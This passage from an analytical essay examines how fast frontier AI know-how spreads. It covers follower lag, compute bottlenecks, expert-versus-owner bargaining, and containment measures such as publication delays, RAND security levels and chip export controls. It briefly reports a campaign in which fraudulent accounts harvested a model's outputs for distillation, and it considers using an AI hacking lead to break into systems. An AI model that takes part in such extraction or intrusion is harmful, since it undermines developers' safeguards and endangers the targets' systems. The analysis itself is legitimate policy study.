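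Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because easy tests also hide differences between models. Every model in CAISI's comparison scored at least 95% on three sets of school math competition problems, so those tests could hardly separate a leader from a follower. Cloutier and colleagues argue that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that no single benchmark can measure the gap across all eras.

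The choice of index can change both the size of the lag and its trend. In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking lag on one Artificial Analysis index to zero on 3 December 2026. He meant the date as a joke and a warning, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's calculation on a related index still put the lag at three months.

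All these estimates start from the date a leading model becomes available, so they leave out the time a lab keeps it to itself, as OpenAI reportedly did for about ten months with its first reasoning model. The measured lag could therefore shrink just because the leaders were holding back their best models for longer.

Some errors make the lag look longer than it is. Researchers who want to keep their test questions private often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse than the originals. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do, because it did not optimise its setup for them. Overall, based on the 2026 evidence, followers seem to be four to eight months behind released models. Their lag in know-how is probably longer because of distillation.

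### How quickly industrial secrets leaked before AI

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic data, from 100 American firms, on how fast companies' technology leaks to their rivals. Rivals generally knew of a decision to develop something within about 12 to 18 months, and generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006), in *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, point out that rivals in the industries Mansfield studied still needed more time to imitate a product after learning about it. Earlier work by Mansfield and two colleagues had estimated that imitating an innovation cost about two-thirds as much as creating it.

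AI followers take four to eight months to learn about a capability and build a model that has it, which is fast compared with a year for the learning alone. But the AI figures start when a product comes out, while Mansfield's 12 to 18 months concern decisions that a firm might make long before then. OpenAI kept its work on reasoning models secret for ten months, which is close to his range. AI know-how seems to spread unusually fast once customers can use the result, but before that it perhaps spreads not much faster than older industrial secrets did.

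The value of a lead also depends on how soon the next product arrives. Raschka's dates imply that Anthropic went from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 in 84 days. If a manufacturer sells the same machine for ten years and its secret gets out after one year, it faces copies for the other nine. If an AI lab's secret gets out after three months, the lab may already have replaced the model, in which case its rivals' copies compete against a newer version.

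### What happens if the leaders speed up

If progress is steady, the two measures are related by a simple formula:

gap = lag × speed of the frontier

Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points and average lag of four months imply that the leaders improve by 2 points a month. If the leaders doubled their speed to 4 points a month and the followers stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 16 points. The followers' models would then be twice as far behind in capability, although the followers would seem to be keeping up if we looked only at the lag in months.

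Two points a month is probably too high a starting speed, because the four-month lag counts near-ties as catching up. Dividing the 8-point gap by the stricter six-month lag gives about 1.3 points a month. That is closer to the rise in Epoch AI's scores for the leading models, from 154.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.2 points a month. Whatever the starting speed, doubling it still doubles the gap if the lag stays the same.

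Mozilla's figures show the same relationship in terms of task length, which is easier to interpret. They use data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. For closed models this length doubled every 5.5 months, and open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind. Closed models could therefore handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If the doubling time fell to 2.75 months and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be about 3. Mozilla found the gap narrowing instead, because the task length for open-weight models doubled every 3.9 months.

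Followers might also fail to speed up when the leaders do. This table starts from Epoch AI's averages and assumes that the leaders double their speed to 4 points a month while the followers continue at 2:

| Months after the leaders speed up | Leaders' gain | Followers' gain | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0 points | 8 points | 4 months |
| 4 | 16 points | 8 points | 16 points | 4 months |
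| 12 | 48 points | 24 points | 32 points | 8 months |

For the first four months the lag does not change, because the followers are still passing levels that the leaders reached at the old speed. A stable lag is therefore poor evidence that the leaders have not started to pull away.

Progress has sped up before. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as others. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is crossed when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from a METR investigation of Anthropic that the company has already crossed it. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation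 and saw only the public version of its report.

A more dramatic figure comes from OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next, so lower is better. OpenAI published this loss on its own code for 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

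Multiplying Epoch AI's 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models by seven would be a mistake, because loss and index points are different scales with no fixed conversion between them. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models much of what they can do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point difference is nearly three times the gap between open-weight and closed models.

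The faster fall in loss may also be temporary. The pseudonymous commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years and that the delayed improvements all arrived at once in early 2026. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. OpenAI's figures also don't cover its followers, whose loss may have fallen faster too, so they give a reason to expect a wider gap but don't measure one.

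### A lead that is always new

Even a very short lag does not rule out an expert class, because a group can stay ahead even if all its secrets eventually spread. Suppose the leading labs discover one important method each month, and each method reaches everyone else four months later. After ten years, outsiders know 116 of the 120 methods. But from the fourth month on, only the labs ever know the four newest. If power comes from the newest knowledge, the spread of older knowledge does not reduce the labs' power.

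This is the most serious objection to the diffusion argument because it could hold even if the argument is right about how fast know-how spreads. But it holds only if the same people stay in front and a lead of a few months is enough to give them power over others.

No single lab has stayed in front. On Epoch AI's index, the lead passed from Google to OpenAI in December 2025, back to Google in February 2026 and to OpenAI again in March. The differences were often smaller than the index's margin of error, so the exact order means little. By December 2026 Anthropic was ahead on the index that Raschka used. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of online notes that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, explains how this could happen. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's original pace had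 been slightly faster than OpenAI's, so it was also faster once both had sped up, and it caught up.

Nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning benefited both labs, but at different times. If that is right, even a leading lab needed about a year to get the full benefit of a rival's method. Anthropic could still have reproduced the basic technique within two weeks, as rumoured, because making a method work is much easier than building a research programme around it.

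However, the lead has moved around a small group of companies. On Epoch AI's index, other large American companies were close behind. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, scored about as well as the leading models of two months earlier. The open-weight developers, most of them Chinese, were four to six months behind on the same index. A customer or a government can use the competition between the leading companies to its advantage, but a change of leader brings people outside those companies no closer to the newest methods.

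The people inside these companies have changed much more than the companies themselves. Zeki's growth figures imply that at least 60% of Anthropic's technical staff, and about half of OpenAI's, had been there for less than a year. A group that more than doubles in a year is not closed in the ordinary sense. Senior positions are more stable. Anthropic became a leader after OpenAI and Google, but former OpenAI employees founded it, and co-founders are still its chief executive and chief science officer.

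The evidence supports the objection for a group of companies and perhaps for their senior people, but not for any one lab or for researchers as a whole. That evidence also covers only a few years. A group that has renewed its lead since 2023 might keep it for decades, but five or ten more years of fast hiring and new start-ups could produce different leaders.

### When a few months would give someone power

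For most work, a short lead gives its holder no power over others. If an older model can do a task reliably, the owner of a newer one has little to offer or withhold. Even a large gap in index points can be irrelevant to a hospital or a tax office. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2, the follower, was the better choice.

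The United States had a much longer lead in nuclear weapons. It was the only country that had them for four years after 1945, and it did not use that time to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. A temporary monopoly, even on a very powerful technology, becomes lasting control only if its owner is willing and able to do something during the lead that others cannot undo after they catch up.

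Hacking is the clearest present case where a lead of a few months might be enough to matter. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Whoever controls access during those months can affect whose systems are repaired first. An organisation that wanted to attack could use the same months to break into systems that nobody else yet knew how to protect, and stolen information or hidden access could remain useful after open-weight models caught up.

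A lead in AI would not necessarily put experts in charge, since executives and governments can decide who may use the leading model. Experts would gain political power as a class only if they controlled how others use the model, or if officials depended so heavily on their advice that they could not refuse it.

A short lead could also last longer if it helped the leader make the next advance. A lab whose best model speeds up its research gets that help several months before its followers do. If the followers get the same speed-up when they reach that level, they may stay a constant number of months behind while the gap in capability grows. If the leader uses its advantage to get better data, more money or more chips in the meantime, the followers may fall further behind in months too. Cotra's judgement about Anthropic suggests that this is more than a distant possibility.

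Such a lead might benefit experts less than the companies that employ them. As AI systems do more of the research, a lab's position depends less on what its researchers know and more on how many copies of its best model it can afford to run.

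## Computing power and the limits of know-how

A company can know how to train a frontier model and still be unable to because it lacks the chips. If know-how spreads while chips stay scarce, chip owners may gain more from the spread than the people who receive the know-how.

### Who profits when a method is easy to copy

In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece explains why other companies often earn more from an invention than the inventor does. He argues that to make money from an invention, a company also needs complementary assets, such as factories, sales networks and repair services. If rivals can easily copy the invention, the profits may go to whoever owns those assets.

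Teece's later version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, describes the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional images of the body. The British company EMI invented it and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide. The American companies General Electric and Technicare were experienced suppliers of medical equipment, and they could take the scanner apart and copy its main features once it was on sale. EMI lost its lead within six years and soon left the business. In 1979, its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the scanner, and losses forced EMI to accept a rescue by another company.

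Inventors do better when they can protect the invention, as Coca-Cola has done with its formula, or when the other assets they need are easy to get. Any inventor of a running shoe, for example, can find a factory to make it. Inventors are at risk when there is a bottleneck, an asset in fixed supply that everybody needs. Teece thought that if established companies had a complete monopoly of such an asset and the invention were easy to copy, they could conceivably take all the profit.

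AI chips only partly fit this description. They are general-purpose in that one lab can use the chips another gives up, and Teece expected companies to easily rent such assets or build more. But nobody can quickly build more of the most advanced chips, so for now they act as a bottleneck.

Teece also expected complementary assets to matter little while an industry is still trying out designs, and a great deal once it settles on one and competes on scale and cost. Most language models already share the transformer design. Even if the field abandoned it, AI labs would still need chips to find the next design, because they spend most of their computing budgets on experiments.

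### The MIT study of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from methods. The three MIT researchers collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. They fitted this equation:

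ln(y_i / (1 − y_i)) = β_0 + β_c × log(c_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

Here y_i is the score of model i as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, which have no ceiling, whereas gains in percentage points shrink as scores approach 100%. The constant β_0 is a starting level, and c_i is training compute, calculated as for DeepSeek-V3 at six operations per parameter per token. The logarithm of compute is to base 10, so β_c is the gain in log-odds from ten times as much compute.

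The other terms separate three kinds of know-how. The last column gives the share of the differences in scores that each term accounts for. This share varies with the group of models that Mertens and colleagues examined.

| Term | What it measures | Share of the differences |
|---|---|---|
| β_c × log(c_i) | Training compute | 32% for all models, 45% for ten major developers |
| δ_t | Shared progress, meaning methods that improved models across the field from one period to the next | 3% to 10% |
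| ν_j | The developer effect, or whatever makes one company's models consistently better for their compute | 14% to 34% |
| ε_i | Everything specific to one model, such as fine-tuning, specialisation and luck | 32% to 47% |

The "secret sauce" in the paper's title is the developer effect. Across the whole sample, compute explains only a third of the differences, and various kinds of know-how may explain much of the rest.

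Compute matters far more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to it. They compared the top model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the top model of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. More compute contributed 2.9, so it alone could account for more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the difference between the two developers added 0.3. The model-specific term subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 did worse than its compute, developer and release date would predict.

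Methods matter more in small models. Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. The compute needed to reach that score fell about 50-fold over the period, or about 8,000-fold when they included minor developers. Shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally to the 50-fold reduction. Part of the developer effect may come from larger "teacher" models, since the equation includes only the compute used to train the small model.

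### What ten times the compute is worth

The estimated value of β_c is 0.789, or about 0.79. The equation can also express any improvement in methods as the extra compute that would have had the same effect. For shared progress, the formula is:

M = 10^(δ_t / β_c) = 10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5

A developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute as a developer in the last period to reach the same score. The next table starts with a model that scores 50% (log-odds of zero) and applies each change separately. A gain of x in log-odds raises the score from 50% to 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

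| Change | Gain in log-odds | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5-fold gain from shared methods | 0.79 × log 7.5 = 0.69 | 67% |
| 10 times the compute | 0.79 × log 10 = 0.79 | 69% |
| 41-fold gain, the gap between efficient and inefficient models from the same developer | 0.79 × log 41 = 1.27 | 78% |
| 61-fold gain, the gap between the most and least efficient developers | 0.79 × log 61 = 1.41 | 80% |
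| 5,000 times the compute | 0.79 × log 5,000 = 2.92 | 95% |

Together, all the methods that spread through the field in this period had slightly less effect than a tenfold increase in compute, while the leaders' compute went through nearly four tenfold increases.

The gap between developers, by contrast, is much larger than tenfold, so a skilled enough team could in principle make up for having only a tenth of the chips. But Nvidia and Microsoft had the highest estimates, and the evidence for such large effects comes mainly from small models. The estimate for OpenAI is about tenfold, with a margin of error from roughly one-fifth to more than 500-fold. We therefore can't tell from the study how valuable the leading labs' secrets are.

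### How far the results apply in late 2026

The data end in March 2025 and depend mainly on one test. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis with a set of difficult mathematics problems and got similar results, although the gain from shared progress was 11-fold rather than 7.5-fold.

They also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. With these models included, compute explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Reasoning models now dominate, so the 80% to 90% figure probably overstates how much depends on the size of the training run alone. Chips are no less important, though, because reinforcement learning and long answers also need them.

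The compute figures for the leading closed models are estimates by outsiders. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 were ten times too high, compute would have contributed 2.1 to the improvement instead of 2.9, assuming the same β_c. The sample is also less varied than it seems, because 770 of the models are versions of 211 base models.

A more serious problem is that β_c depends on which models are in the sample. When Mertens and colleagues used only the 61 larger models from major developers, they found a gain of 0.467 for each tenfold increase in compute, and shared progress of 0.799. At these values, a 5,000-fold increase in compute contributes about 1.7 of the 2.5-point improvement at the frontier. That is still more than any other factor, but shared methods become equivalent to about a 51-fold increase in compute (10^(0.799/0.467)). This estimate isn't better than the main one, since it relies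 on only 61 models and uncertain compute figures, but it suggests that the frontier result depends less on compute than the headline figure implies.

The equation also can't measure know-how that every developer in the sample already had. All 809 models came from teams that could train or adapt a language model, so the results are little help in predicting how a team without that ability would do with 5,000 times the compute. Running a very large training job takes skill too, but the equation counts the result as an effect of compute.

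### Can followers make up for ten times less compute?

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether followers could overcome such a gap by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. It judged each approach by whether it helps followers more than leaders, since an equal benefit to both would leave the gap unchanged.

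Followers have some reason to be more inventive, because they need to save compute and a risky idea costs less to try in a smaller training run. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay for better staff. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Some methods, including the transformer, also save more compute in larger training runs, so the leaders benefit more from them.

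Copying benefits the leaders as well as the followers. For a rough idea of how much companies gain from each other's research, Epoch AI cites a finding that a firm's market value rises 2% to 3% when others working on similar technology spend 10% more on research. Epoch AI says the figure is not directly comparable, but considers the effect far too small to replace nine-tenths of a company's chips.

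Distillation is the most promising approach because it mainly helps whoever is behind. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several tests with one-sixth as much training text. Distillation was only part of its training process, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the benefit in that case. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's chips and distillation is worth a fourfold increase in compute, the remaining gap is 2.5-fold. By the MIT equation, if the follower scored 50%, the leader would score 58%, instead of 69% without distillation.

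Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, but it calls its evidence limited and concedes several objections. Another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that conclusion. Distillation can reduce the computing power needed by much more than sixfold if a follower cares about only a few abilities. Some followers may prefer to compete on price, and China may eventually make enough advanced chips of its own.

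Epoch AI also expects the leaders' use of their own AI systems in research to become important within a few years. This could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

### The compute gap in late 2026

In November 2026, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the US had roughly seven times China's compute capacity. Ownership figures imply a larger difference. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, about a fourteenth as much, and their share was falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Ownership figures leave out the chips that Chinese developers can rent abroad, so the difference in usable compute is probably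 smaller.

Spending plans and chip production give little reason to expect the gap to close soon. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in a single year. On average, each of the four planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June 2026 cites an estimate that Huawei will make 62,000 to 160,000 advanced chips that year, compared with 6.89 million for the United States, both counted in equivalents of the same Nvidia chip. The testimony argues for keeping China short of chips, but notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have themselves called access to chips a major constraint. Export controls are one cause of the shortage.

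OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and Anthropic probably had more than 1 million, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. At that rate, a follower that doubled its spending each year would fall behind Anthropic by another factor of two every year, if both paid similar prices.

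Developers of open-weight models differ widely in how much computing power they have. Brookings considers Chinese start-ups especially short of compute, but Google, Nvidia and Amazon have enormous numbers of chips. Epoch AI found in April that the gap in training compute between open models and the frontier had grown, though open models had not fallen very far behind.

Followers have evidently made up for part of their disadvantage in chips. At the long-run pace, effective compute at the frontier grows about fifteenfold a year, so a lag of four to eight months corresponds to a roughly 2.5- to 6-fold gap in effective compute (15^(4/12) to 15^(8/12)). The gap in chips between the two countries is larger, at sevenfold or more. The comparison is rough because the chip totals include chips that never train a frontier model, but it fits Epoch AI's view that copying and distillation narrow the gap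 without closing it.

### Experts and owners

Much of the compute that AI labs use belongs to other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Even a lab inside a company that owns chips has to compete for them. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports that many of Google's chips are unavailable to Google DeepMind because Google rents them to other firms or uses them for other internal purposes. Google decides who gets those chips, even though DeepMind's researchers may know better than anyone how to use them.

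An example shows how the spread of know-how affects bargaining between the two groups. Suppose a large computing cluster earns $10 billion a year if a skilled team trains and runs models on it, and $4 billion if the owner uses it for something else. The team could earn $1 billion elsewhere. Together, the team and the owner earn $5 billion a year more than they would separately (10 − 4 − 1), and they have to agree on how to divide it.

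If there is one team and several idle clusters, the owners compete for the team. Any of them would accept slightly more than $4 billion, so the team can keep almost $6 billion. If there are several equally good teams and one cluster, each team would accept slightly more than $1 billion, so the owner can keep almost $9 billion. A team is just as skilled in the second case, but it earns less because other teams have the same skill.

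| | Compute is scarce | Compute is plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| **Know-how is scarce** | Experts and owners divide the gain | Experts get most of it |
| **Know-how is common** | Owners get most of it | Competition passes much of it to customers |

When know-how spreads, the situation moves from the upper row to the lower one. The public gets most of the benefit only where compute is plentiful. Where compute is scarce, the spread of know-how shifts bargaining power from experts to the owners of chips. Power over AI could then become more concentrated than before, even if the second step of the diffusion argument is true and no expert class forms. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute, while thousands of people work in research and engineering at the frontier labs.

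Owners of scarce chips gain control as well as money, because they can decide which models developers train and who gets to use them. An expert who objects can resign, but this has little effect if the owner can hire somebody equally good. Experts also tend to move to where the chips are. Wang writes that Chinese researchers move to the United States partly because they have access to much more compute there.

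The computing power is split among five owners, though. Teece considered renting safe when several suppliers offer the same thing, and both OpenAI and Anthropic rent from more than one. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a lab that loses one supplier may find chips elsewhere. Renting is riskier when the supplier can copy the customer's product and compete with it, and Google and Amazon both rent chips to AI labs and develop their own models.

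Teece advised inventors in this position to buy the scarce asset they depended on if they could afford it. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in buying their own chips. If they succeed, the position of the experts who run these labs will rest on control of chips as well as know-how.

### Why owners may still depend on experts

Owners can replace experts only if other people can use the chips equally well, and some evidence suggests that they can't. The large differences between developers in the MIT study are one sign, and the open-weight models of late 2026 are another. Amazon owns far more compute than Moonshot could plausibly have used, but its model Ergo scored 14 points below Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on the index that Raschka used. This shows that owning chips is not enough to produce the best model. It doesn't prove that Moonshot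 has better researchers, because Amazon may have given Ergo only a small part of its chips.

Skill also becomes more valuable as computing budgets grow. A researcher whose idea makes training 10% more efficient saves a lab $1 million on a budget of $10 million, but $1 billion on a budget of $10 billion. This may explain why top researchers' pay is so high even though so much of their know-how is spreading. The pay suggests that the best people are still scarce, but it also reflects the chips they work with. Many of them could not earn nearly as much at a lab with a hundredth of the compute.

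The MIT figures don't establish that a small group of experts holds the decisive skill. Efficiency varied 41-fold between models from the same developer, even after Mertens and colleagues allowed for release dates. Some of that variation comes from tuning models for particular subjects, and some may be chance. If even the developers can't reliably repeat their best results, owners will struggle to tell which researchers are worth a large share of the profit.

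Experts would keep much of their bargaining power if the best teams stayed well ahead of ordinary ones and owners could tell the difference. They could use it to demand higher pay and a say in how a lab deploys its models. To get that say, they would have to act together, which Coser and Bell doubted technical experts would do. An owner who can satisfy the most valuable researchers individually, with money and access to chips, does not have to share control with the group.

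## How labs and governments try to stop the spread

Experts' bargaining power depends partly on how many other people have the same skill, and labs and governments can try to keep that number low. None of their measures blocks every way the skill can spread. For example, a lab can delay publishing its methods, but its researchers can still resign and take their skill to a rival.

### Delaying papers

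Google DeepMind waits six months to publish some generative AI papers that it considers strategically sensitive. The Financial Times based its April 2025 report on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan writes that DeepMind also tightened its internal review, so researchers found it harder to publish papers that showed flaws in its products or gave away methods with commercial value. In response to the report, DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing.

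Delaying a paper hides the method, but competitors can still see the result. RoseTTAFold and DeepSeek-R1 each reproduced much of a new capability in only months, without the leader's paper. Large competitors can also hire people who know unpublished methods. University researchers, small companies and others with no other source are mostly the ones who wait the full six months. A delay may therefore widen the gap between the leading labs and everyone else more than the gaps among the leading labs.

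Hiring figures give some support to Zeki Data's suspicion that the rules made DeepMind less attractive. According to Nolan, the lab made 49% of research and engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23 and 18.6% three years later. But the first figure dates from well before the reported change, and other labs were expanding quickly. OpenAI left its training method out of the GPT-4 report in 2023 and its research staff still grew by about 97% a year, so secrecy alone does not keep researchers away.

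Secrecy may drive away people who had expected something else. A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, and then had to build products. People who join OpenAI today know that they may not be able to publish. If this explanation is right, secrecy hurts recruitment mostly when a lab changes its rules, and much less when the lab was secretive from the start.

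### Limiting who can use the strongest models

Labs can also restrict access to the models themselves, as Anthropic does by not selling Claude in China. But most other people can buy access to its leading public model, Claude Fable 5.2, and a rival can pose as an ordinary customer. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that 24,000 fraudulent accounts had collected 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 each, few enough to look like normal use.

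A lab that served only selected customers would be harder to deceive. If it had 100 customers, each would have to collect 160,000 exchanges to reach the same total. A large company might produce that many in its normal work, but the lab would know whom to investigate. A customer who took part would also risk losing access to a model that its competitors couldn't get.

Limited access also delays followers, because they can't study a model's behaviour or test their own models against it. But the lab loses revenue and user feedback, while its rivals can sell a slightly weaker model to everyone it turns away. A lab therefore can't easily restrict access for long unless it is far ahead or a government requires others to do the same. The American government has already intervened with one model, Fable 5, which it withdrew around the middle of June 2026, though Anthropic later released two successors.

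Whoever chooses a model's users also gains some power over them, for example by deciding which banks can repair their software first. Lab executives or officials hold that power, and the researchers who built the model may have no part in the choice.

### RAND's five security levels

Publication delays and access rules don't cover most of what a lab knows, since methods also exist in code, internal documents and conversations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five security levels for protecting this knowledge. Each level is designed to protect against a stronger opponent than the one before and includes the measures of the levels below it.

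| Level | Opponent | Opponent's resources for one operation | Examples of what changes at the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic computer security |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal divisions between projects, screening of new staff, monitoring of unusual behaviour |
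| 4 | Leading state services in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Strict travel rules, review of publications, remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated buildings, security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

The resources at level 3 describe outside groups. A disloyal employee has far less money but already has access.

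Many labs may already have most of the measures at levels 1 and 2. Level 3 resembles what defence contractors do, and its restrictions begin to slow everyday work. Levels 4 and 5 would probably reshape how a lab operates. At level 4, for instance, employees must report certain relationships and take holidays, so that colleagues can notice irregularities while someone is away. Labs might need government help with clearances and secure buildings, and some preparations take years.

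Even this would not guarantee success. For levels 1 to 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe systems that can "likely" stop the opponent, or most of its operations. For level 5, they say only that one could plausibly claim this. They do not recommend a level, so each lab has to decide how much an insight is worth and who might want it. A lab could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2.

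The levels draw on the judgement of 20 specialists. Ten attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in writing. They largely agreed about the lower levels and the importance of screening staff and dividing knowledge, but disagreed about the most expensive measures. Specialists from the intelligence services mostly considered physically shielded rooms essential against foreign states, while some from conventional cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were worth the money.

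The group generally agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would be disruptive, but differed over whether the protection justified the disruption. Only one of the 20 members had expertise in AI research, so the group was better qualified to judge the threat than to estimate how much the security measures would slow a lab down.

### Dividing a method among the staff

The main principle behind the levels is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Its effect can be large. Assume again that each employee has an 8% chance of joining a rival in a given year and that they decide independently. If 15 people know a whole method, the chance that at least one of them takes it to a rival within a year is:

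1 − 0.92^15 ≈ 71%

Now suppose the lab divides the method into three parts and gives each part to five of the 15 people. A rival needs somebody from each group, and the chance that all three groups lose at least one member to rivals is:

(1 − 0.92^5)^3 ≈ 4%

The true chance is even lower, because all three people would have to join the same rival. But a competent rival could work out some of the method itself, and if it needed only two of the parts, the chance would be about 12%.

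Dividing research into compartments is difficult because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, a rule that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider particularly hard to reconcile with AI research. A team might also repeat an expensive experiment because it didn't know that another team had tried it and failed. A lab also can't compartmentalize what its researchers already knew when it introduced the rule.

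### American controls on chips

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. It has changed the rules several times, and in January 2026 it began considering export licences for Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, case by case. The controls limit how much computing power Chinese labs can use to apply published research, though their researchers can still read it.

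If chip controls triple the price of computing power for a Chinese lab, a fixed budget buys a third as much. At the long-run pace, better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third in about 13 months, so the lab could produce that result about a year late. American labs could use the same methods, however, and would still get three times as much compute for the same money. Chip controls can therefore preserve a gap even if every method spreads, whereas secrecy cannot.

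Chip export controls also give Chinese developers more reason to look for methods that save compute, and when companies like DeepSeek publish these methods, American labs benefit too. But the controls also mean that fewer Chinese engineers get to practise on very large training runs, which is how people acquire the judgement that papers don't convey. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

### China's draft export list

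China now wants to control exports of its own AI technology. On 16 October 2026 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to a national list, which would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 23 of the 40 concern AI. The ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work.

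Most of what foreigners currently learn from Chinese labs would remain available under the draft. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it applies when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology abroad, but not when foreigners use the model over the internet. It also exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Exempting public technology is realistic because no government can take back weights that people have already downloaded.

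The effect on future releases is less certain. If a company needed even a simple licence to publish a model like Kimi K3, officials could refuse one when they thought the model too valuable to share. Chinese labs supply most of the strongest open-weight models, so refusals would cut off many foreign developers from new ones.

The commerce ministry's revision is routine and not directed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The timing gives this some support, since PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that China and the United States were making progress in talks on AI safety, including a system for notifying each other of dangerous incidents.

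### Travel limits on Chinese researchers

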